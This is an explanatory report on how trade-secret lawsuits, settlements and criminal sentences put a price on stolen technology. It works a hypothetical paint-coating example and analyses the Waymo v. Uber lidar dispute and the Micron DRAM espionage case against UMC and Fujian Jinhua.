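# Trade-secret damages and settlements as evidence of what stolen technology is worth

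## What a court figure says about a secret's worth

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which holds most federal criminal law, covers formulas, prototypes, manufacturing processes, financial data and computer code. Facts that an employee carries away in memory can also qualify under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states. The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. A competitor may still arrive at the same knowledge through its own research, or by buying the product and taking it apart.

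A trade secret has economic value by definition, but the definition does not set an amount. Owners need an estimate to decide how much to spend on security, and governments need one to gauge the harm from industrial espionage. AI developers have the same problem with model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are plainly worth guarding, but it is hard to tell how much security they justify.

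Appraisers value most things by comparison. They price a house, for example, by what similar houses sold for. But trade secrets have no open market price, as a legal analysis on JD Supra notes. An owner who licensed a secret widely would soon have no secret left, so appraisers seldom have past licences to compare. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Monetary Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2023), written by a group of trade-secret specialists at a nonprofit legal institute, adds that some lawyers think licensing a company's most closely guarded secrets to a competitor would defeat the purpose of having them. It also cites the legal scholar Elizabeth Rowe's finding that just under 5 percent of trade-secret damages awards from 2000 to 2014 took the form of a licence fee.

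Lawsuits serve as evidence of what a trade secret is worth because nothing better is available. Litigation forces companies to open their files and hire economists, and eventually someone puts a figure on the secret. Farrow (2026), in *Trade secrets, AI and the new scrutiny of big damages awards*, reports that US trade-secret filings reached a record in 2025, particularly those relating to AI.

A court figure may be a claim, an award or a settlement. A claim is the sum a plaintiff asks for, usually backed by an expert whom the plaintiff pays. An award is the sum a jury or judge grants, which an appeals court may later strike out. A settlement is the sum the parties agree on to end the case. Settlements seem to be the best evidence of the three, although the parties may have valued something other than the secret. Their advantage is that they yield a revealed valuation, meaning a value inferred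 from what parties actually paid, accepted or demanded rather than from what they say a thing is worth.

### One theft, many sums

The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* gave trade-secret owners the right to sue for misappropriation in federal court. It offers the same basic measures of damages as the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form.

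Suppose Alder, a paint company, spent $40 million developing a secret process for a heat-resistant coating. Birch, a rival, bribes an engineer for the files. Birch could have developed a similar coating itself for $30 million, but with the files it reaches the market two years sooner. In those two years it sells $100 million of the coating and makes a $20 million profit. Alder would otherwise have made $40 million of those sales, and the other $60 million comes from buyers Alder would never have reached.

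The first measure is the owner's actual loss. Alder has to show that it would have made the sales without the theft, and deduct the extra costs of making them. If Alder keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, its lost profit on $40 million of sales is $12 million. It could add other losses, such as those from cutting its prices to compete with Birch.

Unjust enrichment measures damages by the defendant's gain. One version uses the defendant's profits, which for Birch are $20 million. Alder may combine these with its own loss as long as no dollar is counted twice. Birch made $8 million of its profit on sales it diverted from Alder, which the lost-profit figure already covers, so Alder can add only the remaining $12 million, for a total of $24 million.

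Another version of unjust enrichment is the avoided development cost, the $30 million of research that Birch never had to pay for. Appeals courts disagree about when a plaintiff may recover this, and New York's highest court has ruled it out under that state's law unless it stands in for the plaintiff's own losses. Where a court allows it, Alder might also claim the benefit of Birch's head start, the time Birch gained by using the stolen secret instead of developing the product lawfully. Birch saved $30 million and earned $20 million in two years when it would otherwise have had nothing to sell, so the claim would total $50 million. Alder would need to persuade the court that the two amounts do not overlap.

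The remaining basic measure is a reasonable royalty, the licence fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on. Courts usually imagine that negotiation taking place just before the theft and rely on what the parties expected at the time. If Birch's business plan had forecast $200 million of sales, a 5 percent royalty would be $10 million, compared with $5 million on its actual sales.

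This measure can produce a figure when the others cannot. In *University Computing v. Lykes-Youngstown*, a 1974 case that the Sedona Conference treats as a leading authority, the defendants had taken a computerised inventory system but had not yet sold it. The plaintiff could not show a specific loss, and the defendants had made no profit. The appeals court still upheld $220,000, based on testimony that the plaintiff had once offered the system to a third party at that price. That is closer to a market price than most cases get, but an offer to sell shows only what the owner would have accepted.

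Finally, if the theft was wilful and malicious, the court may punish the defendant by adding exemplary damages of up to twice the award, which can triple the total.

| Measure applied to Birch's theft | Damages ($ million) | With maximum exemplary damages ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 5 percent on actual sales | 5 | 15 |
| Alder's lost profit | 12 | 36 |
| Birch's profit | 20 | 60 |
| Alder's lost profit plus Birch's profit on other sales | 24 | 72 |
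| Birch's avoided development cost | 30 | 90 |
| Avoided development cost plus head-start profit | 50 | 150 |

The highest figure is thirty times the lowest, even though nobody in the example lied or miscounted. Apportionment, which means separating the part of a profit or price due to the secret from the part due to everything else, could widen the spread further. If half the customers bought Birch's coating because they liked its spraying equipment, a court might cut the $20 million profit to $10 million.

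Much of the spread comes from the difference between the secret's value to the owner (what the owner loses through the theft) and its value to the thief (what the thief gains from it). Alder is $12 million poorer, while Birch is $50 million better off than if it had done its own research. The owner's loss can also exceed the thief's gain. If Birch had botched its launch and posted the process online, it would have gained nothing, and Alder would have lost the secret for good.

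Some courts let an owner whose secret has been destroyed in this way recover what it spent on development, which for Alder means $40 million. But research spending measures effort rather than value. One federal court excluded an expert's testimony, reasoning that the method could assign the same value to a worthless secret as to one worth millions. The thief's avoided cost has a similar weakness and is best read as part of an upper limit. A rational Birch would pay no more for the files than what it would cost to do the work itself plus the value of the time saved, and it might pay far less if it doubted that the coating would sell.

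Occasionally an outside transaction gives a court firmer evidence of value. In *Wellogix v. Accenture*, a dispute over stolen software, venture capital groups had earlier paid $8.5 million for 31 percent of Wellogix, the plaintiff, which implies that the whole company was worth about $27 million. Wellogix's damages expert relied partly on that investment to estimate damages of $27.8 million, and a software expert testified that the company's value had fallen to zero. The jury awarded $26.2 million, and the appeals court upheld the award. The estimate drew on a price investors had actually paid, although they were buying a share in the whole company, including its staff and prospects, rather than a copy of its code.

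Courts do not usually demand this much precision. A plaintiff must prove that the theft caused damage, but the amount can be an approximation with a reasonable basis. The Sedona Conference concedes that the principles for trade-secret damages vary more than those for other kinds of intellectual property. It has since tried to make trials more consistent. Cooley's *Sedona Conference Publishes Model Jury Instructions on DTSA’s 10th Anniversary* (2026) describes its model jury instructions, which took three years to draft. Even with perfect instructions, a plaintiff in Alder's position could still choose among several lawful measures and would have an incentive to lead with the largest.

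### Sentencing loss, fines and restitution

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. The dollar figure that prosecutors and newspapers quote most readily from criminal cases is the sentencing loss, which US sentencing guidelines use to set the recommended punishment. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827*, in force since November 2024, it is the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm that resulted and that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Intended loss is the financial harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict, even if the plan could never have worked. The court uses the thief's gain instead only if there is a loss that it cannot reasonably determine. For trade secrets, the guideline commentary quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lets judges estimate the loss from the cost of developing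 the secret or from the fall in its value.

A court's loss figure can differ widely from what a secret is worth, as *United States of America v. Yu Xue* shows. Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, took about 200 documents for the benefit of a start-up in China. The government's economist put the intended loss above $1 billion, while the defence put it at zero. The judge found zero because prosecutors had tried to prove only what the information cost to develop and what it might sell for, and had not shown that Xue and a co-defendant set out to cost the company money. The appeals court agreed. The sentencing guidelines would have recommended life imprisonment on the government's figure, but recommended 12 to 18 months without it, and Xue received eight months. Because the finding concerned intent, it does not establish what the documents were worth, though the judge added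 that the defence had also rebutted the government's valuation.

Judge Covington (2026), in *United States of America v. Juan Martinez*, writing for another federal appeals court, approved a loss calculated quite differently. Martinez had used stolen Gulfstream documents to help a start-up test its anti-icing system for aircraft wings. A Gulfstream finance manager testified that if the start-up succeeded and sold the system to competitors, Gulfstream could expect to sell at least three fewer jets, at about $65 million each and a profit margin of 20 to 25 percent. The trial judge had accepted the profit on three jets as the intended loss for a co-conspirator, but counted only one jet for Martinez, whom the judge thought less culpable, and placed the loss between $9.5 million and $25 million. The threefold difference between two losses from the same conspiracy against the same company therefore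 came from the judge's view of how much blame each man deserved.

The punishment for a given loss also changes over time. In *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026), the U.S. Sentencing Commission notified Congress of amendments set to take effect on November 1, 2026. According to the law firm Benesch, the amendments halve the number of steps in the loss table and make it less severe.

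Criminal fines have a different basis. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an organisation convicted of stealing trade secrets can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. If the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government, the $5 million figure rises to $10 million. This is one of the few places where Congress has told courts to consider a secret's value to the thief, but that value is used only to set the maximum, and a judge can fine well below it.

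Restitution is money a convicted defendant must pay the victim for losses actually suffered. The Congressional Research Service (2014) says it aims to make victims whole "and no more". Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the government must prove the loss, and a judge may decline to order restitution for a property crime if calculating the loss would complicate sentencing too much. Restitution also covers some of the victim's expenses from taking part in the investigation and prosecution. It can therefore be small even when the secret is valuable. If a thief copies a file and is caught before using it, the owner may have suffered little loss beyond the expense of helping the prosecutors.

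### What a settlement prices

Settlements avoid the artificiality of these rules, since the parties can agree on any sum they like. To see what the sum means, it helps to work out which sums each side would accept. Let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning and *D* the award the parties expect if the plaintiff wins. Each side also has legal costs that it would save by settling now. If both care only about the average outcome in money, then:

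- the plaintiff accepts anything above *pD* minus its own costs;
- the defendant pays anything up to *pD* plus its own costs.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of winning, the expected award if it wins is $500 million, and each side has $20 million in remaining costs. The average outcome of a trial is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million. After paying its lawyers, the plaintiff would be left with $130 million on average, so it should refuse less than that. The defendant would lose $170 million on average, so it should pay up to that much. Any settlement between $130 million and $170 million, far below the $500 million award, leaves both better off than going to trial. The exact amount depends on patience and bargaining skill.

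Suppose the two sides disagree on the odds, with the plaintiff putting its chance of winning at 50 percent and the defendant still putting it at 30. The plaintiff now wants at least $230 million, the defendant will pay no more than $170 million, and the case goes to trial. With $40 million of combined costs and $500 million at stake, the two sides can settle only if the plaintiff's estimate is no more than 8 percentage points above the defendant's. Such disagreement is one reason the cases with public verdicts are an unrepresentative sample of all thefts.

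Besides awarding damages, a court can issue an injunction, which forbids further use of the secret and may take a product off the market. Suppose a win for the plaintiff would bring an injunction that costs the defendant $400 million in lost business and is worth $100 million to the plaintiff. The defendant's limit rises to 0.3 × ($500 million + $400 million) + $20 million, or $290 million. The plaintiff's minimum rises to 0.3 × ($500 million + $100 million) − $20 million, or $160 million. The middle of the range rises from $150 million to $225 million, although the secret is the same.

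An injunction adds more when the defendant would find it harder to do without the secret. If engineers could design around the secret for $50 million, that figure replaces the $400 million in the calculation, and the defendant's limit drops to $185 million. If the secret is built into a product that brings in billions and can't be removed quickly, the threat of an injunction may be worth many times what the secret contributes. In exceptional circumstances, the U.S. Code lets a court weaken that threat by allowing the defendant to keep using the secret in return for a royalty. The Sedona Conference advises parties to consider injunctions and money together from the outset, since their position on one affects the other.

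The expected award also reflects more than the secret's worth. In Alder's suit, *D* would be a weighted average of the sums in the table, which range from $5 million to $150 million. The weights would depend on which measure the judge allows and how angry the jury is likely to be. Part of *D* may be exemplary damages, which don't measure the secret's worth.

An outsider also cannot recover *D* from the settlement. If each side faces costs of $20 million and there is no prospect of an injunction, a payment of $150 million fits a 30 percent chance of winning $500 million, a 60 percent chance of winning $250 million, or a 5 percent chance of winning $3 billion equally well. The payment is the price of ending the lawsuit, and inferring the secret's worth from it requires independent evidence about the odds or the stakes, such as an expert report that became public or a judge's ruling on what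 the plaintiff could prove.

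## Waymo v. Uber: one theft priced from $605,000 to $1.86 billion

*Waymo v. Uber* is one of the few settled cases with enough evidence to show what the two sides were bargaining over. The public record includes the report of Uber's damages expert and a ruling in which the judge examined the figures of Waymo's expert. Reporters also learned a good deal about the settlement talks.

The dispute began in Google's self-driving car project, which later became a separate company, Waymo. According to the trade publication Carrier Management, Waymo's lawsuit alleged that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on the project, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files in December 2015. Levandowski left Google and in early 2016 co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. Uber signed a merger agreement with Otto on April 11, 2016, according to the later *Settlement Agreement* between Levandowski,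 Uber and Google, and completed the purchase that August. Uber also promised to cover Levandowski's legal liability for past "Bad Acts". IPWatchdog's *Waymo v. Uber Shows Even Epic Battles Can Be Resolved* (2018) calls the transaction very unusual.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Fortune's *Waymo v. Uber* (2018) recounts that Judge William Alsup, in a ruling unsealed that May, ordered Uber to return the files but let its self-driving programme continue. Alsup wrote that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had taken files that might contain trade secrets. He also made Waymo narrow its list of more than 100 alleged secrets for trial, and it chose nine. Most concerned lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to surrounding objects with laser light.

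### What Uber paid for Otto

The price Uber paid for Otto is disputed evidence of what the secrets were worth to Uber. News reports put the price at $680 million, about 1 percent of Uber's stock. Waymo alleged that Uber had bought Otto to get the secrets, and argued that paying such a "remarkable sum" for a company with few assets showed this. Uber replied that it had bought talent.

Uber probably paid much less for Otto, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. An Uber vice president testified that the company had promised about 12 million shares, contingent on milestones, plus $100,000 in cash, apparently for each employee. At Uber's 2016 valuation, the shares were worth about $566 million. But Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, before he had earned any of his 5.31 million shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later proposed to buy Uber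 shares at about $33 each. At that price, the remaining 6.69 million shares were worth $221 million.

Even that figure assumes that Otto's team met its milestones. In *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic*, Uber's damages expert, Bratic (2017), wrote that the team had not yet met any and that only 20 percent of the milestone payments depended on laser work. A fifth of $566 million is about $113 million, which would have bought everything Otto was to deliver on lasers, including lawful work. The price of Otto is therefore a loose upper bound on what Uber paid for the lidar secrets, if it paid for them at all.

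### How one slide became $1.859 billion

Neither company had made a profit from driverless rides, and Waymo did not claim lost profits. Its expert, Michael Wagner, instead measured damages by Uber's gain. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Wagner's reasoning in *Order Excluding Michael Wagner, Restricting Use of Financial Evidence at Trial* (2017), and many of the figures come from Bratic's report.

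The calculation started from a slide that Nina Qi, a corporate development manager at Uber, made in January 2016 while Uber was considering buying Otto. Qi estimated how much extra profit Uber would make if it launched self-driving cars one or two years sooner. The figures are present values, meaning Qi discounted profits expected in later years.

| Qi's assumption | One year sooner | Two years sooner |
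|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 13 cities by 2022 | $836 million | $1.69 billion |
| Optimistic: 30 cities by 2022 | $1.585 billion | $2.61 billion |

Wagner then estimated how much time each secret had saved Uber. For two, he relied on another Waymo expert, Lambertus Hesselink, who thought number 25 had saved two years and number 111 one year. For six others, he used Uber's own estimates of how long an outside contractor would need to redesign the disputed parts of its lidar. Wagner assumed each secret had brought forward Uber's entire launch by the time needed to develop that secret independently. Multiplying those times by Qi's baseline figures gave $1.69 billion for number 25 alone.

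As an alternative, Wagner calculated a reasonable royalty. He started with the extra profit, considered 15 factors that courts commonly use, and raised the figure by 10 percent. For secret number 25, the royalty was $1.69 billion × 1.10, or $1.859 billion, the headline claim. Uber's lead lawyer had told the court that Waymo wanted $2.6 billion for one secret, which matches the top of Qi's optimistic range. Waymo called that false and said it sought $1.859 billion for number 25 and less for the others, according to International Business Times' *Waymo disagrees with Uber, says it 'only' seeks $1.86bn*.

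A royalty normally leaves the user with some of the profit. An actual 10 percent royalty would have been $169 million. Under Wagner's version, Uber would have paid all the profit it expected to make from the secret, plus another $169 million. Bratic objected that no rational company would sign such a licence. Alsup thought Wagner had called the figure "ten percent" to make it look more reasonable.

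Wagner also calculated what Uber had saved in development costs. In his notes of a January 2016 meeting with Levandowski, Uber manager John Bares had written that Levandowski's advice might save months of work, and that a month cost $20 million. At that rate, two years come to $480 million and one year to $240 million. This method requires no profit forecast, and it cuts the figure for number 25 by more than two-thirds.

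But the $20 million was Uber's monthly spending on its whole self-driving programme. Bratic pointed out that the hardware department, which did more than develop lidar, spent about $1.9 million on staff in June 2017. Two years of those staff costs would be about $46 million. Bares also testified that he had been thinking of Levandowski's general know-how, not anything that belonged to Google.

### Why the judge excluded the expert

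In November 2017, three months before the trial, Alsup barred Wagner from testifying. One of his main objections was that Wagner had not isolated the value of the trade secrets. Qi's slide covered everything Uber might gain from buying Otto, including a team of experienced engineers and the disruption of competitors' work. Wagner conceded elsewhere in his report that the benefit of recruiting engineers had nothing to do with the theft, but he did not deduct that benefit.

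Waymo suggested that Wagner had used the slide only to convert time into money, which would avoid the problem of apportionment. His figures would then depend entirely on his estimates of the time saved, which were also flawed. He used Uber's redesign times but ignored Uber's statement that the redesigns would not significantly affect its launch date.

Wagner also assumed that the time saved by different secrets should not be added together, because engineers could work on several parts of the lidar at once. But if so, it is hard to see why one missing part would have delayed the whole car. If the savings were added together, eight secrets would have brought the launch forward by nearly four years and earned Uber over $5.5 billion on the optimistic figures, more than twice Qi's highest estimate for the entire Otto purchase.

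Wagner based his valuation of number 90 on an actual purchase instead. Uber had acquired Tyto, a lidar company that had allegedly used the secret, so Hesselink thought the secret had saved two years and five months. Wagner valued it at $8 million, the cash part of Tyto's purchase price. The deal also included Tyto's employees, equipment and other intellectual property, so Alsup called it absurd to attribute the whole sum to one secret. Bratic compared the result with number 25, which Wagner had valued at more than 200 times as much even though it had supposedly saved less time.

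Judge Alsup also objected that Wagner brought no expertise, because his calculations were simple multiplication that Waymo's lawyers could do in front of the jury themselves. He therefore allowed Waymo to show the jury Qi's slide and the $20 million estimate, but without an expert's endorsement. He did not decide what the secrets were worth, and a very large verdict remained possible.

Waymo had similar trouble with its own costs. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* reports that Waymo estimated the cost of developing each of several secrets at $1.1 billion, which was the cost of the entire self-driving programme since it began. In later filings Waymo put the cost of individual secrets at between $50 million and $1 billion. Alsup doubted that the comparison with Uber's costs would be useful, and required Waymo to get permission before showing its estimates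 to the jury.

### Uber's answer

Bratic concluded that Uber had gained nothing from the secrets. Asked to assume that Uber had used them and benefited, he put the gain from all nine at no more than $605,000, the cost of redesigning the disputed lidar parts independently at $200 an hour for engineers and $60 for technicians. Uber supplied the estimates, and two technical experts working for Uber considered them reasonable.

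The cost for trade secret number 111 was $200, the price of one hour of an engineer's time. Wagner calculated a royalty of $919.6 million for the same secret, about 4.6 million times as much.

The table compares the two experts' figures. Bratic reproduced Wagner's royalties, and removing the 10 percent increase gives the profits and months on which they were based.

| Secret | Months saved, according to Waymo's experts | Wagner: extra profit ($ million) | Wagner: saved costs ($ million) | Wagner: royalty ($ million) | Bratic: redesign cost ($) |
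|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1,690 | 480 | 1,859 | No value |
| 111 | 12 | 836 | 240 | 920 | 200 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 284 | 81 | 312 | 112,160 |
| 96 | 1.5 | 105 | 30 | 116 | 114,040 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 96 | 28 | 106 | 208,920 |
| 13 and 14 | 1.3 each | 94 each | 27 each | 103 each | 126,080 for both |
| 7 | 0.6 | 43 | 12 | 48 | 43,600 |

Bratic gave no value to number 90 either. Number 25, the most expensive item on Waymo's list, was a collection of test scenarios for self-driving cars. Bratic noted that Hesselink had identified at most six scenarios that Uber allegedly took, while Wagner had priced the whole collection.

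The experts differed most over whether the secrets had brought forward Uber's launch. Bratic counted only the cost of doing the work and valued any time saved at zero. He argued that teams were working on hardware, software and maps in parallel, so Uber could have hired more engineers to redesign the lidar and still launched on the same date. Regulators might also delay any launch for years, in which case finishing the technology early would gain Uber little. Wagner instead assumed that each month needed to develop a part would have delayed the whole programme by a month.

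A small change in Bratic's assumption would have greatly changed his estimate. If saving a year was worth $836 million, as in Qi's baseline, saving a single day was worth about $2.3 million, nearly four times Bratic's total for all the secrets, and saving a week was worth about $16 million. So the damages depended mainly on whether lidar was delaying the rest of the car, an engineering question that neither damages expert was qualified to answer.

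Qi's profit forecast was also shaky. She testified that, to her knowledge, nobody had reviewed the slide, and that she had only tried to show what an earlier launch would be worth if it happened. Uber's staff had marked presentations of the underlying business model "highly speculative". Bares testified that his expectation that Otto would speed up Uber's programme lasted only three or four weeks, starting in early January 2016, when Qi was making the slide. By August he expected the purchase to be a setback. Another slide in Qi's presentation valued Google's entire self-driving division at $2.1 billion, so Wagner's royalty for one collection of test scenarios was 89 percent of the value of the whole division.

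Bratic also cited an email from Google engineer Sasha Zbrozek about the electronics designs that Levandowski had accessed. Zbrozek wrote that Google had considered the designs low-value enough to think about storing them outside its own systems, and that the real value had historically been in software. The email is some evidence against a claim of hundreds of millions of dollars for a lidar part, though one engineer's opinion does not establish what the files were worth to Google.

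Still, $605,000 is probably too low if Uber did use the secrets. The estimates came from the defendant and covered the cost of producing a replacement design, but not the value of knowing which approaches fail, which can be the most useful thing a rival learns. Bares wrote in his note that advice about "what to try and not try" could save months. He meant lawful advice, but stolen test results or designs could save time in the same way.

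### What the settlement paid for

The trial began on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled before the fifth day of testimony. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its equity, worth $244.8 million at a valuation of $72 billion, according to Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018). The usual figure of $245 million depends on that valuation, because Uber was still private and paid in shares. Bloomberg's *Inside the Abrupt End of Silicon Valley's Biggest Trial* (2018) gives a range of $153 million to $245 million, and the lower figure implies a valuation of $45 billion.

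Waymo first demanded at least $1 billion, a public apology and an independent monitor, and Uber refused, according to a Reuters report carried by Voice of America. Bloomberg dates the $1 billion demand to October 2017, before Alsup excluded Wagner. In the week of the trial, Waymo asked for $500 million in stock and for outside monitoring of Uber's software. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, liked the deal, but the board rejected it on Tuesday, as The Drive's *Waymo's First Settlement Offer to Uber Was Twice as Harsh* also reports. By Thursday night, Waymo had accepted about half that amount.

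The secrets had not changed in those two days. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, had testified without doing the damage Waymo's lawyers hoped for, and two jurors later said his composure had impressed them. If the trial had continued, Larry Page, the head of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, would have had to testify too. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bloomberg that Waymo was struggling to establish key elements of its case, while the revelations at trial were hurting Uber.

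If both sides have the same legal costs and split the savings from settling equally, the settlement should equal *pD*, where *p* is Waymo's chance of winning and *D* is the expected award if it wins. The experts' figures give a range of possible values for *D*, and dividing the settlement by each one gives the corresponding *p*.

| Expected award (*D*) | *p* if the shares were worth $245 million | *p* if they were worth $153 million |
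|---|---|---|
| $1.859 billion: Wagner's royalty for number 25 | 13% | 8% |
| $836 million: extra profit from one year | 29% | 18% |
| $480 million: two years of saved costs | 51% | 32% |
| $240 million: one year of saved costs | Over 100% | 64% |
| $605,000: Bratic's maximum | Over 100% | Over 100% |

Exemplary damages would lower the implied odds of a Waymo win further. Tripling $1.859 billion gives almost $5.6 billion, and a 4 percent chance of losing that much would justify settling for $245 million. Uber may have settled to avoid a small chance of a huge verdict or roughly even odds of a moderate one.

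The table shows that the damages Bratic calculated cannot explain the payment. Even if a jury had tripled his $605,000, Uber would have owed less than $2 million. But the payment does not prove that the secrets were worth hundreds of millions, because Uber had other reasons to pay. Khosrowshahi was planning to take the company public the following year and did not want the lawsuit to complicate the sale. Uber had also just sold shares to SoftBank at a large discount, so giving up a little more equity seemed acceptable to end an embarrassing dispute he had inherited from his predecessor. In his public statement, *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Khosrowshahi (2018) expressed regret but said the company did not believe that any secrets had reached Uber or that it had used them.

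Besides giving Waymo shares, Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software and accepted an independent review. The lawsuit had concerned only hardware. Bloomberg reports that Alphabet cared more about these protections than about the money. If so, Waymo may have accepted a lower payment in return for them, and $245 million understates what it got.

In April 2019, before its stock market listing, Uber disclosed that the software reviewer's interim findings were mixed and could add to its costs, according to Wccftech's *Uber to Face Costly Reckoning as Expert Review Finds Continued Infringement*.

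### Levandowski's plea and the arbitration award

The criminal case produced much smaller sums. In 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, and prosecutors dropped the others. That count concerned a single file of weekly status updates on Google's project. Levandowski admitted downloading it to benefit himself and Uber, and that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million.

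Wagner's royalty for number 25 is more than 1,200 times the $1.5 million, but the two sums concern different information. The $1.5 million was also a term of a plea agreement. Levandowski had good reason to keep it low, because a higher figure would have raised his recommended sentence, and the prosecutors avoided having to prove a larger loss. Alsup, who also presided over this case, called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen.

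He sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. The exact amount suggests that someone added up bills, perhaps for Waymo's help with the investigation, rather than estimating the value of a secret, but the prosecutors' announcement gives no breakdown.

A separate arbitration between Google and Levandowski produced a far larger award, $179 million, but it concerned his contract and bonus and did not put a price on the secrets. A California judge upheld the award in March 2020, and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million, too little to pay it in full, according to FreightWaves' *Former Uber exec files for bankruptcy after losing $179M dispute with Google*. His lawyers later asked the bankruptcy court to approve a settlement with Google and Uber (Keller Benvenutti Kim, *Motion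 Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)*), so the $179 million is also an unreliable guide to what Google eventually collected.

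## Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua: memory-chip technology

The alleged buyer of the secrets in the Micron case was a company owned by the Chinese state, rather than a commercial rival as in *Waymo v. Uber*. The evidence includes a contract setting out what that company would pay to have similar technology developed. The parties agreed on the price before anyone had filed a lawsuit, so neither had a legal reason to exaggerate it.

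The technology was DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018), Attorney General Jeff Sessions valued the world's DRAM supply at nearly $50 billion. Micron, based in Idaho, had 20 to 25 percent of the market. The few companies that could make advanced DRAM guarded their methods closely, and China had made acquiring the technology a national priority.

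### How the files left Micron

The main account of the alleged theft is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Chen Zhengkun, the president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, resigned in July 2015 and joined United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) that September as a senior vice president. UMC is a Taiwanese foundry, meaning it makes chips that its customers design, and it had no advanced DRAM technology.

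In January 2016, Chen helped UMC negotiate an agreement with Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip company that the Chinese state was setting up with $5.65 billion. UMC would develop a DRAM manufacturing process, Jinhua would mass-produce the chips, and the two would own the technology jointly. Jinhua would provide $300 million for development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. Jinhua had no team that could develop the process quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *UMC Settles Technology Theft Legal Battle With Micron*.

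Chen also recruited engineers from Micron's subsidiary. J.T. Ho joined UMC in November 2015, allegedly bringing Micron files with him. Kenny Wang followed in April 2016, after downloading more than 900 files and telling Micron that he was leaving to work for his family's business. Prosecutors identified eight trade secrets in this material. The labels in nanometres (nm) name chip generations, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

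| Secret | Form | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the stolen information together | Micron's process for making DRAM, including secrets 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 233-page document | Every manufacturing step for the 25nm chip |
| 3 | Spreadsheet | Implant settings for each type of transistor in the 25nm chip |
| 4 | Spreadsheet | Implant settings for the software that tracks 25nm production |
| 5 | Spreadsheet | Design rules for the 25nm chip, such as the distances between its elements |
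| 6 | 302-page document | Manufacturing steps for the 20nm chip and the upgrade from 25nm |
| 7 | 360-page document | Manufacturing steps for the "1xnm" chip, Micron's most advanced |
| 8 | 260-page document | Summary of the 1xnm process and the reasons for changes between generations |

The later cases centred on the design rules. Prosecutors alleged that in July or August 2016 Wang gave data from that spreadsheet to a UMC colleague, and that it went into version 0.1 of UMC's own design rules.

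UMC and Jinhua also applied for patents that allegedly contained information from secrets 2 and 6. Anyone can read a published patent, so if the allegation was true, Micron could have permanently lost those secrets even if Jinhua never sold a chip.

### The $8.75 billion estimate

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the secrets were worth at least $400 million and up to $8.75 billion to UMC and Jinhua, including the research and other costs the two companies avoided by not having to reproduce the secrets themselves. The indictment contains no calculation for either figure.

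The lower figure equals the fee that Jinhua had promised UMC, so prosecutors may have taken it from the contract. If they did, they attributed the whole fee to the secrets, although it also had to pay for the work of UMC's engineers. Waymo's damages expert made the same mistake by attributing everything Uber hoped to gain from buying Otto to the secrets.

The upper figure, $8.75 billion, is harder to explain. It equals eight to eleven months of Micron's DRAM revenue, which Sessions's market figures imply was roughly $10 billion to $12.5 billion a year, and about one and a half times Jinhua's state funding. A successful Jinhua might eventually have earned that much, but it would have needed factories, equipment, staff and customers as well as the secrets. Prosecutors applied the range to the secrets together "and each of them". Read literally, this means that a single spreadsheet of implant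 settings was worth at least $400 million.

The allegation mattered because the maximum fine can be three times a stolen secret's value to the company that took it. Congress added this multiple in January 2013 for economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls (U.S. Code, 2017), and extended it to ordinary trade-secret theft in May 2016 (U.S. Code, 2021). Before these changes, the maximums were flat sums, which a large company could treat as a modest cost of doing business. Ho and Wang had left Micron with the files by the end of April 2016, before the extension, but prosecutors charged UMC and Jinhua with a conspiracy and with possession of the secrets that continued into 2018.

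Penalty sheets attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* apply the threefold multiple to both companies. Tripling the indictment's range of $400 million to $8.75 billion gives $1.2 billion to $26.25 billion, which is consistent with the department's announcement that each company faced a maximum fine of more than $20 billion. But the statute bases the fine on a secret's value to the organisation being fined, while the indictment gives one range for UMC and Jinhua together. UMC might have gained its fee and a share in the technology, while Jinhua might have gained a whole memory business.

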